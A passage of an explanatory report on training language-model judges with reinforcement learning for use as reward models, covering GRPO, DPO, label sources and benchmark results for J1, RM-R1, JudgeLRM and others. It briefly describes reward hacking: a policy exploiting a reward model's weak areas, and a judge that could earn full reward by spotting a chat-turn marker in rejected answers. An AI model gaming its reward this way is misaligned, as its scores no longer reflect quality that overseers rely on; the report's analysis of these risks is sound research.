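# Judge models trained with reinforcement learning as reward models, and how far their verdicts match human judgement

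## What a judge model is and how it becomes a reward model

A judge model is a language model that evaluates another model's answers. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a verdict, which can be a choice of the better answer, a score, or a yes or no on some criterion. Developers first used judges to compare finished chatbots. They now also use them during training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward for the model that wrote the answers. Since 2025, developers have trained the judges themselves with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that received higher rewards.

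*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compares two judges on a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is a full sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The first judge, an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was prompted to compare the answers. It considered criteria such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and picked B as the more detailed answer. The second judge, a copy of the same model that the researchers had trained to judge, also noted that A lacks depth. It then noted that the user had asked for two species and B gives three, and it picked A. Mahan and colleagues count A as correct.

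The simplest way to turn such a verdict into a reward is to give the preferred answer 1 and the other 0. A model trained on the verdict for A moves towards short answers that respect the number in the question. A model trained on the verdict for B, with the same prompt and the same two answers, moves towards longer lists. Mahan and colleagues also give a finer conversion, for an answer that the judge compares with a fixed reference answer. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the new answer, the reward is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the judge runs 32 times and prefers the new answer 24 times: p is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.10. A 16–16 split gives a reward of zero. (A unanimous vote would give infinity, so anyone using raw vote counts has to cap the value somewhere.)

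### Scalar reward models and rule-checked answers

Developers already had two ways of producing rewards before they began using judge models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the older method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

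The usual reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs one number for an answer and writes no reasoning. Architecturally it is a language model with a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token and produces a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Training needs a link between these scores and the human choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at

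$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss for a pair in which the annotator chose y_w is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A single score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

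In principle this method works for any task on which people can state a preference. It does worse on answers unlike those in the training comparisons, and on answers whose quality takes some reasoning to judge. Mahan and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning steps in mathematics, code and logic. The scalar models picked the dataset's preferred answer in about 94% of held-out pairs. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance. The untrained judge with a prompt scored 76.6%, and a judge trained on UltraInteract to reason before its verdict scored 87.2%. These results come from one base model and one narrow training set, so they show that scalar models can fail badly when the data shifts, but are little evidence of how often they do.

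The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no reward model. As Lambert describes it, RLVR replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run. If the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the check is a set of unit tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise.

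The check works only for tasks with an answer key. Lambert contrasts these with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which no program can look up. Advice, summaries and fiction also have no answer key.

### Generative reward models and the forms a verdict takes

A generative reward model is a judge whose verdict serves as a reward. It writes the verdict as ordinary text, so it can reason first, and new instructions can adapt it to a new kind of task. Mahan and colleagues use the name both for a model that outputs only the letter of the better answer and for one that writes its reasoning first. Most of the judges in later sections are of the second kind.

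Because the judge's reasoning varies between runs, a developer can also run it many times and take the majority verdict. In the same experiments, voting over 32 runs added 1.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following prompts, and 3.8 points on RewardBench. Each extra vote requires the judge to generate its full reasoning again, which takes a lot of compute when it has to score every answer in a training run.

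Judges work in three formats. In pairwise judging, the model sees a prompt with two answers and names the better one. Under the widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat evaluation, the judge must write a short explanation, then A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, but pairwise judges still often change their verdict when the two answers swap places. This fault is called position bias, and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of the main problems to train away.

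In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer and gives it a score, such as from 0 to 10. The order of answers therefore cannot affect the score, but the judge has to apply the same scale to every answer without seeing others for comparison. Listwise judging puts several answers into one prompt and asks for a ranking or a score for each. The choice also affects the number of model calls. Judging eight answers to one prompt takes eight pointwise calls or one listwise call, while comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if the developer runs both orders.

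A rubric splits a pointwise verdict into smaller questions. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibit. Its ten items are five hard rules, such as whether the answer contains exactly five distinct artifacts, and five looser principles, such as whether the language is engaging. The judge decides each item, and a formula combines the results. Some items can be checked almost by rule, but others still depend on the judge's taste.

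### Training the judge, then training the policy

The work in this report has two training stages. During judge training, the model receives a prompt and some answers for which a dataset already records the correct verdict. It makes several attempts, each consisting of reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward for each verdict that matches the label. During policy training, the judge supplies the rewards for training another model, called the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training shifts it towards the answers that the judge rated higher. In either stage, a rollout is one sampled output of the model being trained, which is reasoning with a verdict for the judge and an answer for the policy.

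Judge training turns an open-ended task into one that a program can check. A program can't grade an explanation of opportunity cost, but it can check whether a judge chose the explanation that the dataset lists as better. The hard part is then getting the label right. Policy training usually has no such label, so the judge's mistakes go into the reward. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Bias is worse in a reward because random errors tend to cancel over many updates, while a steady preference for, say, longer answers pushes every update in the same direction.

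Both stages commonly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the model samples a group of G rollouts, and each receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes how far each rollout stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

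The quantity A_i is called the advantage. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. GRPO also limits the size of each step and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need.

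If a judge produces eight rollouts on one pair of answers and five reach the correct verdict, those five each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

- The mean is 5/8 = 0.625.
- The standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484.
- A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77.
- A wrong rollout gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29.

These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing by eight. Software that divides by seven, the convention for estimating spread from a sample, gives +0.72 and −1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternative loss functions for such training, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

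If all eight verdicts are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair. Lambert reports that, for this reason, many developers of reasoning models train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Rare outcomes have more weight. If only one of the eight verdicts is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the others.

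When a judge supplies the rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in its scores. Suppose a pointwise judge gives seven of a policy's answers 8 out of 10 and the eighth a 9. The eighth answer's advantage is again +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. The one-point difference may come only from randomness in the judge's sampling, but it produces as strong an update as a real difference in quality.

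Training compares only the judge's verdict with the label, and the basic form of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A judge that reasons badly but reaches the right verdict therefore gets the same credit for its reasoning as one that reasons well.

Another problem is that the policy changes while the judge stays fixed. *DeepSeekMath* raised this for scalar reward models, noting that an old reward model may no longer be adequate for the current policy. It generated new training data from the policy's latest outputs, continued training the reward model on a mixture with 10% old data, and then resumed training the policy. Two rounds of this improved results on mathematics benchmarks, with the larger gain in the first round. The labels came from checking final answers, so new ones were easy to produce. For an open-ended task, someone or something has to judge the new answers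 before the judge can be trained on them.

### From prompted judges to trained ones

Researchers used automatic evaluators as rewards before judge models existed. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the practice to translation and summarisation systems trained to increase their word overlap with a reference text. Those systems sometimes produced disfluent text that scored well. Researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human preferences for games and robotics in 2017 and applied it to text summarisation in 2020. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced part of the human labelling with a language model that chose between answers using written principles.

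In 2023 the MT-Bench paper made the prompted judge popular. It used strong models that had not been trained specifically to judge. According to Mahan and colleagues' summary, these models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

In 2024 several groups trained judges, mostly on reasoning that the judges had written themselves. Mahan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had it write reasoning and a verdict for each labelled pair. They then trained the model on this reasoning in two ways. In the first, they kept only the reasoning that led to a correct verdict and trained the model to reproduce it. In the second, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The better output was reasoning that ended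 in a correct verdict, and the worse was reasoning that ended in a wrong one.

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the prompted model agreed with the label 67.75% of the time. Training it only on its own successful reasoning left agreement at 67.4%. DPO raised it to 73.9%, level with the scalar reward models, and also gave the best result on RewardBench, 81.9% against 77.8% for the prompted model. The gain came when training used the judge's mistakes as well as its successes. GRPO also uses mistakes, since it gives wrong rollouts negative advantages.

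Training on reasoning from other sources worked less well. Mahan and colleagues showed a model the correct verdict and had it write a justification. A judge trained on those justifications matched DPO on UltraFeedback but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning reached only 62.6% on UltraFeedback. The researchers suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the judge would write on its own.

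The headline result of 73.9% measures the trained judge's agreement with another model, because UltraFeedback's labels come from AI feedback. The abstract nonetheless describes the judge as matching human preference judgements. The experiments also test only judging accuracy and do not test what a policy would learn from such a judge.

From spring 2025 researchers moved to online reinforcement learning, in which the judge keeps producing new verdicts during training and learns from each batch. *J1*, an early example, uses GRPO. Lambert argues in the September 2026 version of his book that the leading general models are already trained extensively for judging, and that developers generally need their own judge only when the task involves substantial private information. He also writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

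### The benchmarks and their labels

Such claims rest on a few test sets. Each measures how often a judge, given answers to the same prompt, picks the one the benchmark lists as better. Frick, Li and colleagues built two of them in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE).

| Benchmark | What it contains | What decides the correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models, in more than 121 languages | Votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models |
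| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Answer checks from five existing benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following |
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | Largely known correct answers; Lambert places it among tests with known true answers |
| RewardBench 2 | A later benchmark under the same name, for general chat and preferences | No direct record of users' votes |
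| JudgeBench | 350 difficult pairs by GPT-4o in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | Correctness of the answer |
| RM-Bench | About 4,000 samples with subtle differences in content and distracting differences in style | Content, whatever the style |

Only PPE Preference records choices that ordinary users made between two answers. A high score on JudgeBench is evidence that a judge can find errors, which is a different skill from predicting what people like. Sample counts also vary between papers. Whitehouse and colleagues list 10,200 samples for PPE Preference, while its makers list 16,038, so scores from two papers may not cover the same pairs.

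The scoring rule also differs between benchmarks. On PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, *J1* reports accuracy with the answers in one random order, so random guessing would score 50%. On JudgeBench it reports position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. A score of 60% is therefore mediocre under the first rule but fairly good under the second.

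Frick and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well a model trained with it performs. They had nine reward models pick preferred and rejected answers from the same pool, then used DPO to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each one's picks. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models in 12,190 votes. Accuracy on the human preference set predicted the resulting ranking better than the other measures did, and the correlation peaked at 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model near its weakest category of prompt. They explain this by arguing that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. None of the nine was a judge that writes out its reasoning, and DPO on a fixed pool gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than GRPO does. Even so, four of the nine trained copies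 scored slightly lower than the original Llama model, though the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

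## Training labels, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An example for judge training usually consists of a prompt x, two answers y_a and y_b, and a label l that names the better answer. The judge's own choice is l̂. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, define the aim as finding the judge parameters θ that maximise the expected number of matches:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b,\,l)}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{l} = l)\big]$$

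The term in brackets is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. This makes a subjective judgement checkable, but it also rewards any rule that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to quality. What a judge learns therefore depends heavily on where its labels came from.

### Deliberately worsened answers and answer keys

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on about 22,000 pairs without human preference labels. They took the pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. About 17,000 of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, a language model distorted the user's instruction and answered the distorted version. That answer became the rejected one, and an answer to the original instruction became the preferred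 one.

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes under 30 minutes, and the distorted instruction drops the word "vegetarian". The rejected answer might then be a clear, well-organised recipe for chicken. A judge can't reliably spot the problem from the quality of the writing, so it has to compare the answer with the request.

This method needs few resources to teach a judge whether an answer does what the user asked. It teaches much less about choosing between two answers that both do so but might differ in tone, depth or how much knowledge they assume. The labels can also be wrong. If the distortion changes very little, the "rejected" answer may be just as good as the other one, but the judge still loses its reward if it rates them equally.

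The remaining prompts come from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Whitehouse and colleagues report 5,000 of these prompts, while Saha and colleagues report 4,141, along with 17,588 from WildChat. A Mixtral model wrote several solutions to each problem. Solutions with the right final answer became preferred answers, and those with the wrong one became rejected answers.

Labels from an answer key are more reliable than labels from distorted instructions, and they train a judge to look for errors. However, they treat all solutions with the right final answer as equal, even if one reaches it through a faulty step or is harder to follow.

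RM-R1's training data also includes 8,000 code examples in which a model deliberately put bugs into working programs. The dataset's creators removed comments that pointed out the bugs, since a judge could have used them to identify the broken version. A judge trained on these pairs of working and broken programs learns to find the kinds of bugs that models insert on purpose, which may differ from the mistakes models make when trying to write correct code.

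### A stronger model's scores and human choices

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from a stronger model, GPT-4. Its 100,000 training examples come from an earlier project, JudgeLM, in which GPT-4 scored each of two answers from 1 to 10. Scores contain more information than a choice of the better answer, because they also show how far apart the answers are, such as 9 against 2 or 7 against 6. GPT-4 can also score answers to any prompt it can read, including those without an answer key.

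The drawback is that the training reward measures agreement with GPT-4's scores, while Chen, Hu and colleagues describe the goal as scores that align with human judgements. The judge therefore gains reward by copying GPT-4's preferences, even for things that people don't care about, and loses reward when it corrects GPT-4's errors.

Human choices are the most direct evidence of what people like, and they can reflect qualities such as tone that are hard to write into a rule. Saha and colleagues avoided them because they are expensive, often require experts for code and mathematics, and come without the annotator's reasoning. Each label records only which answer won, so the judge has to learn why from many examples.

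Collected preference data can also contain accidental clues to which answer was preferred. RM-R1 started from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a widely used mixture of preference pairs from several sources. The researchers found that one source made up about 30% of the dataset and had a marker that opens a chat turn consistently in its rejected answers but never in its preferred ones. Its preferred answers were also typically single-turn and its rejected answers multi-turn. A judge could have earned the full reward on those pairs by searching for the marker. The researchers removed the whole source, which was mainly mathematics and code, and added other data for those subjects.

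The final RM-R1 training set has about 72,000 pairs and mixes most of these kinds of label. About a tenth comes from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings. Other parts cover safety, bias towards long answers, planted bugs and steps in mathematical solutions. In papers on judges, "preference data" therefore often means a mixture in which people chose only some of the labels.

### The same pairs with DPO and with GRPO

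J1 and EvalPlanner share their training pairs, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of training methods. EvalPlanner's judge first writes a plan for evaluating the answers without seeing them, then carries out the plan and gives a verdict. In one example, a user asks for two attributes of a restaurant. The plan is to check that an answer gives those two attributes, with the right values, and nothing else. The judge then rejects an answer that gives four attributes.

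Training proceeds in three steps:

1. For 5,000 prompts, the starting Llama model writes five plans per prompt and eight executions per plan, four for each order of the two answers. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on one successful text per prompt.
2. A round of DPO on the same prompts trains the model to prefer successful texts to unsuccessful ones.
3. The updated model writes new plans and executions for the remaining prompts, and a second round of DPO uses those.

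Each DPO pair contains a successful and an unsuccessful execution of the same plan. If three of the four executions in one order reach the right verdict, the plan yields three pairs. If all four do, it yields none. Writing c for the chosen text, r for the rejected text, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \log\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right]\right)$$

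where β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Because c and r begin with the same plan, the plan's contribution to the two logarithms is identical and cancels. The loss therefore teaches the judge how to carry out a plan and gives no direct signal about which plan to write. Saha and colleagues write that these pairs also teach better plans, but any such effect has to be indirect, through weights that both parts share.

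J1 has no supervised stage. It starts from an ordinary Llama chat model and uses GRPO, with five rollouts for each prompt. The rollouts can differ from the first word, so when the judge chooses poor criteria and fails, the negative advantage applies to the criteria as well as to the rest of the rollout. J1 also always trains on texts sampled from a recent version of the judge, whereas EvalPlanner samples new ones only twice.

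With 70-billion-parameter models, J1 scored 69.6 on PPE overall, the average of the benchmark's human-preference and correctness halves, and EvalPlanner scored 67.9. The gap was larger with 8-billion-parameter models, where J1 scored 59.8 and EvalPlanner 54.1. The smaller EvalPlanner scored lower than the model it was trained from, which scored 55.5. Taking a majority vote over 32 runs raised J1's score to 70.4 for the larger model and 61.3 for the smaller one.

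The table compares four models with 70 billion parameters. R1-distilled Llama is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger model R1. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built, has 205 pairs of answers to instructions with several constraints, such as a word limit and a required word. Like JudgeBench, it uses position-consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Untrained Llama | R1-distilled Llama | EvalPlanner | J1 |
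| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

J1 is ahead of EvalPlanner on every row except RewardBench, but several of the leads are small. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and J1's lead of 3.4 points there could be chance. The lead on PPE comes from more than 20,000 pairs and is harder to attribute to chance. But each score comes from a single trained model, and training again with a different random seed might change it.

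The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of J1 to report by its accuracy on RewardBench, which favours J1 on that benchmark, while Saha and colleagues chose their version of EvalPlanner using held-out training pairs. The prompts differ too, though the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored about the same with an EvalPlanner-style prompt. Online training with GRPO still seems to have a real advantage over two rounds of DPO for the small judge, and a modest one for the large judge.

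### Imitating a reasoning model

DeepSeek produced the R1-distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 outputs from R1. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, these models start from the same Llama models as J1. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model scored 46.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 48.6 for Llama without either kind of training, so learning to reason like R1 didn't help it judge those pairs consistently. J1 scored 60.0.

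Distillation helped a lot on other benchmarks. J1's training raised Llama's score on RM-Bench by 13.2 points, and distillation alone raised it by 11.3. On PPE Correctness, the gains were 7.2 and 5.4 points respectively. Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 beats the distilled models by large margins on all benchmarks, but in their table its lead is less than two points on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, and 0.2 on human preferences. The large leads are on RewardBench, JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval.

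One possible reason is that general reasoning is enough to check a mathematical solution, while checking an answer against a detailed request benefits from training on that task. J1's distorted-instruction pairs are close to what FollowBenchEval measures. Another possible reason is that J1 saw every training pair in both orders, while the distilled model had no such training. This would make J1 more consistent and help it on the two benchmarks that require correct verdicts in both orders.

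This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the distilled model learned from 800,000 general examples and J1 from 22,000 examples of judging. DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters and no special training as a judge, beat J1 on every benchmark in the table except RewardBench. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 was better at checking reasoning (97.4 against 94.9), but J1 did better on hard chat prompts (90.1 against 83.6) and safety (91.9 against 86.4).

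### What each stage adds

Most judges of this generation go through supervised training before reinforcement learning. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first train DeepSeek-GRM on successful verdicts from untrained judges. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) also start with supervised training on a small curated set, then use reinforcement learning to improve the judge's reasoning. The offline variant of their method needs an extra critic model to construct the good and bad examples that the judge learns from.

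| Judge | Supervised stage | Reinforcement or preference stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J1 | None | GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs |
| JudgeLRM | None | GRPO on 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4 |
| EvalPlanner | Its own successful reasoning on 5,000 prompts | Two rounds of DPO |
| RM-R1 | 8,700 explanations by stronger models | GRPO on 64,000 mixed pairs |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Successful verdicts of untrained judges, plus general instruction data | GRPO on 237,000 examples |
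| Think-J | A small curated set | Reinforcement learning, offline or online |

For RM-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an explanation and a verdict for each selected pair. About a quarter of the verdicts disagreed with the label. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 was given the failed explanation and the correct answer, and wrote a corrected version. The judge was trained on these 8,700 texts, then trained with GRPO on the rest of the data, with seven rollouts per pair.

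Chen, Li and colleagues tested how each part of this method affected the RewardBench score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 85.8 without further training and 89.5 with reinforcement learning alone. Prompting the judge to write its own rubric raised the score to 90.1. Prompting it to decide first whether the task was chat or reasoning, and to solve reasoning problems itself before judging, raised the score to 90.8. Adding the explanations from Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning raised the final score to 91.4.

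Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained on RewardBench, and the distillation stage for 0.6. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so 0.6 points is roughly the standard error of one of these scores. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, which is true only in the sense that the full method scored higher.

Distillation played a larger role in a second experiment, which averaged scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB (a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness with about 25,800 cases). RM-R1 averaged 79.2 after distillation alone and 81.2 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the distilled model on the full dataset's answers, without reasoning, reached only 77.8. Most of that shortfall came from RMB, where the score fell from 72.0 to 65.4. On RewardBench, the answer-only model was 0.2 points behind RM-R1.

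This last comparison changes both the training method and whether the model reasons before its verdict, since RM-R1 does and the answer-only model doesn't. A cleaner test would compare fine-tuning on a further 64,000 written explanations with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. The smaller dataset does allow a fair comparison between reasoning and answers, because both models trained on the same 9,000 or so examples. Training on explanations averaged 79.2, and training on bare answers averaged 76.6.

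Chen, Li and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting reinforcement learning to help after distillation. Suppose a judge can use either a sound criterion, such as accuracy, or a shortcut, such as length. Call D the cases in which the two disagree, H the successful outputs and L the unsuccessful ones. Supervised training usually keeps only H. If disagreement is more common among failures, then

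$$P(D) = P(D \mid H)\,P(H) + P(D \mid L)\,P(L) \;>\; P(D \mid H)$$

For example, suppose half of all outputs succeed, and the shortcut and the sound criterion disagree in 5% of the successes and 25% of the failures. They then disagree in 15% of all outputs, but a model trained only on the successes has few chances to learn that the shortcut is wrong, because they disagree in only 5% of its training cases. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so its training includes more of these disagreements. The argument is valid if its assumption holds, but the researchers' benchmark results don't measure how often a real judge's shortcuts and criteria disagree.

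Without distillation, a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew steadily longer during training, and its reward dropped sharply near the end. When the model was distilled first, the reward rose smoothly. Chen, Li and colleagues compare the two judges on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge without distillation gave relevance a weight of 40%, had no criterion for accuracy, and chose a list of 11 symptoms. The distilled judge gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose a shorter list with explanations, which matches the label. But its reasoning against the longer list included the claim that vision loss isn't typical of the disease, although sickle-cell disease can damage eyesight. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it would not have corrected this claim.

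DeepSeek-GRM's experiments separate the two stages most clearly. The judge writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For the supervised stage, Liu and colleagues sampled several judgements per prompt, then discarded the wrong ones and any prompt on which every judgement was right. For some samples they told the model which answer was best, but the hints sometimes led it to skip the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. This resembles the poor results that Mahan and colleagues had with justifications written after the fact.

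Averaged over RewardBench, RMB and the two halves of PPE, the results were:

- 66.1 with neither stage, though with general instruction data
- 68.8 with the supervised stage only
- 68.7 with reinforcement learning only
- 69.9 with both

Each stage alone adds about 2.7 points and together they add 3.8, so their gains overlap substantially. Leaving out the general instruction data lowered the score more than leaving out either stage, to 63.3 for the supervised model.

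Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning appeared only when several verdicts per case were combined by voting. With one randomly sampled verdict per case, the supervised judge scored 67.8 and the fully trained judge 67.9. With eight votes, they scored 69.3 and 70.6. Reinforcement learning may have made the judge's errors more varied, so that they cancelled out more often in a vote.

Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model from the same Gemma base, on all the data such a model could use. It averaged 68.6, slightly below the judge. But it beat the judge on both halves of PPE, scoring 68.3 against 64.7 on human votes and 66.7 against 59.8 on correctness. The judge's higher average came from RewardBench and especially RMB. Whether reinforcement learning makes judges better than scalar models therefore depends on the benchmarks, even when the base model and most of the data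 are the same.

JudgeLRM offers the simplest comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same Qwen models on the same GPT-4 scores, once with reinforcement learning alone and once with supervised fine-tuning. They tested both versions against GPT-4's labels and on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 cases that people labelled win, tie or loss. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with the label.

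| Model | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B, untrained | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 3B, supervised | 83.6 | 70.6 |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 83.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 83.7 | 78.3 |

The supervised model and JudgeLRM, which was trained with reinforcement learning, learned to predict GPT-4's labels about equally well, but JudgeLRM predicted human labels better. JudgeLRM also reasons before giving scores, whereas the supervised model's published sample output gives the scores first and a short explanation afterwards. JudgeLRM's advantage on human labels may therefore come from the reasoning, from reinforcement learning, or from both.

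Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that reasoning is the cause. Across five types of task, JudgeLRM's advantage over the supervised model grew from zero on office software, where 7% of cases required reasoning, to 4.5 points on entertainment, where 29% did. Five task types are few for a trend, and the percentages of cases requiring reasoning come from automatic ratings that can be wrong. One published rating concerns two answers, x = 2 and x = 0, to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rating's explanation calls x = 2 correct, but substituting 2 gives −20. All three human annotators recorded a tie.

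*CompassJudger-2* (2025) describes another generalist judge trained with verifiable rewards and compares it with its predecessor. At 7 billion parameters, the score on RewardBench rose from 83.2 to 91.0. At 32 billion, the score fell from 77.6 to 73.0 on a test that involves choosing between two answers and among several. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

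### Better judgement or better formatting

A program has to find the verdict in the judge's text before comparing it with the label. A judge that reaches the right verdict but writes it in the wrong place gets no credit, so some of the gain from training could come from learning where to write the verdict.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares two ways of scoring models after short GRPO runs. Strict scoring requires the expected output format, while lenient scoring is less strict about format. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised strict accuracy on a different test, MATH-500, by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03. About three quarters of the apparent improvement was therefore formatting. The finding applies to short runs, and models may learn more from longer training.

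*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a control for this problem, a copy of the agent trained with the same data and training budget as the main model but rewarded only for well-formed output. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, this copy scored 15.1, compared with 13.0 for the untrained agent, so rewarding format alone gave a small gain. An equivalent control for a judge would be to train on J1's pairs and reward any verdict that the program can read, right or wrong. The main experiments on J1, JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM have no such control.

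The RM-R1 results give some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning improves more than formatting. The model had already learned the output format during distillation, and reinforcement learning still added 2.0 points. In the version without distillation, reinforcement learning lowered the score on easy chat prompts from 95.8 to 92.5 but raised it from 74.3 to 81.5 on hard chat and from 86.3 to 94.4 on reasoning. The untrained model could follow the format, since it must have produced readable verdicts on nearly all the easy chat prompts to score 95.8. It may have done so less reliably after long reasoning about a hard problem, so some of the gain on the harder prompts could still come from better formatting.

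The closest 2026 experiment concerns a safety classifier, which labels content as safe or unsafe and explains why. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by GRPO, using the same 2 million examples. The supervised model generally did as well or better when it gave its label before its explanation, which suggests that its reasoning wasn't improving its labels. The researchers report that GRPO aligned the reasoning with correct labels. They still trained the released model with supervised training alone, on the full dataset, because it was faster and simpler to run.

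## How the judge's own reward is designed

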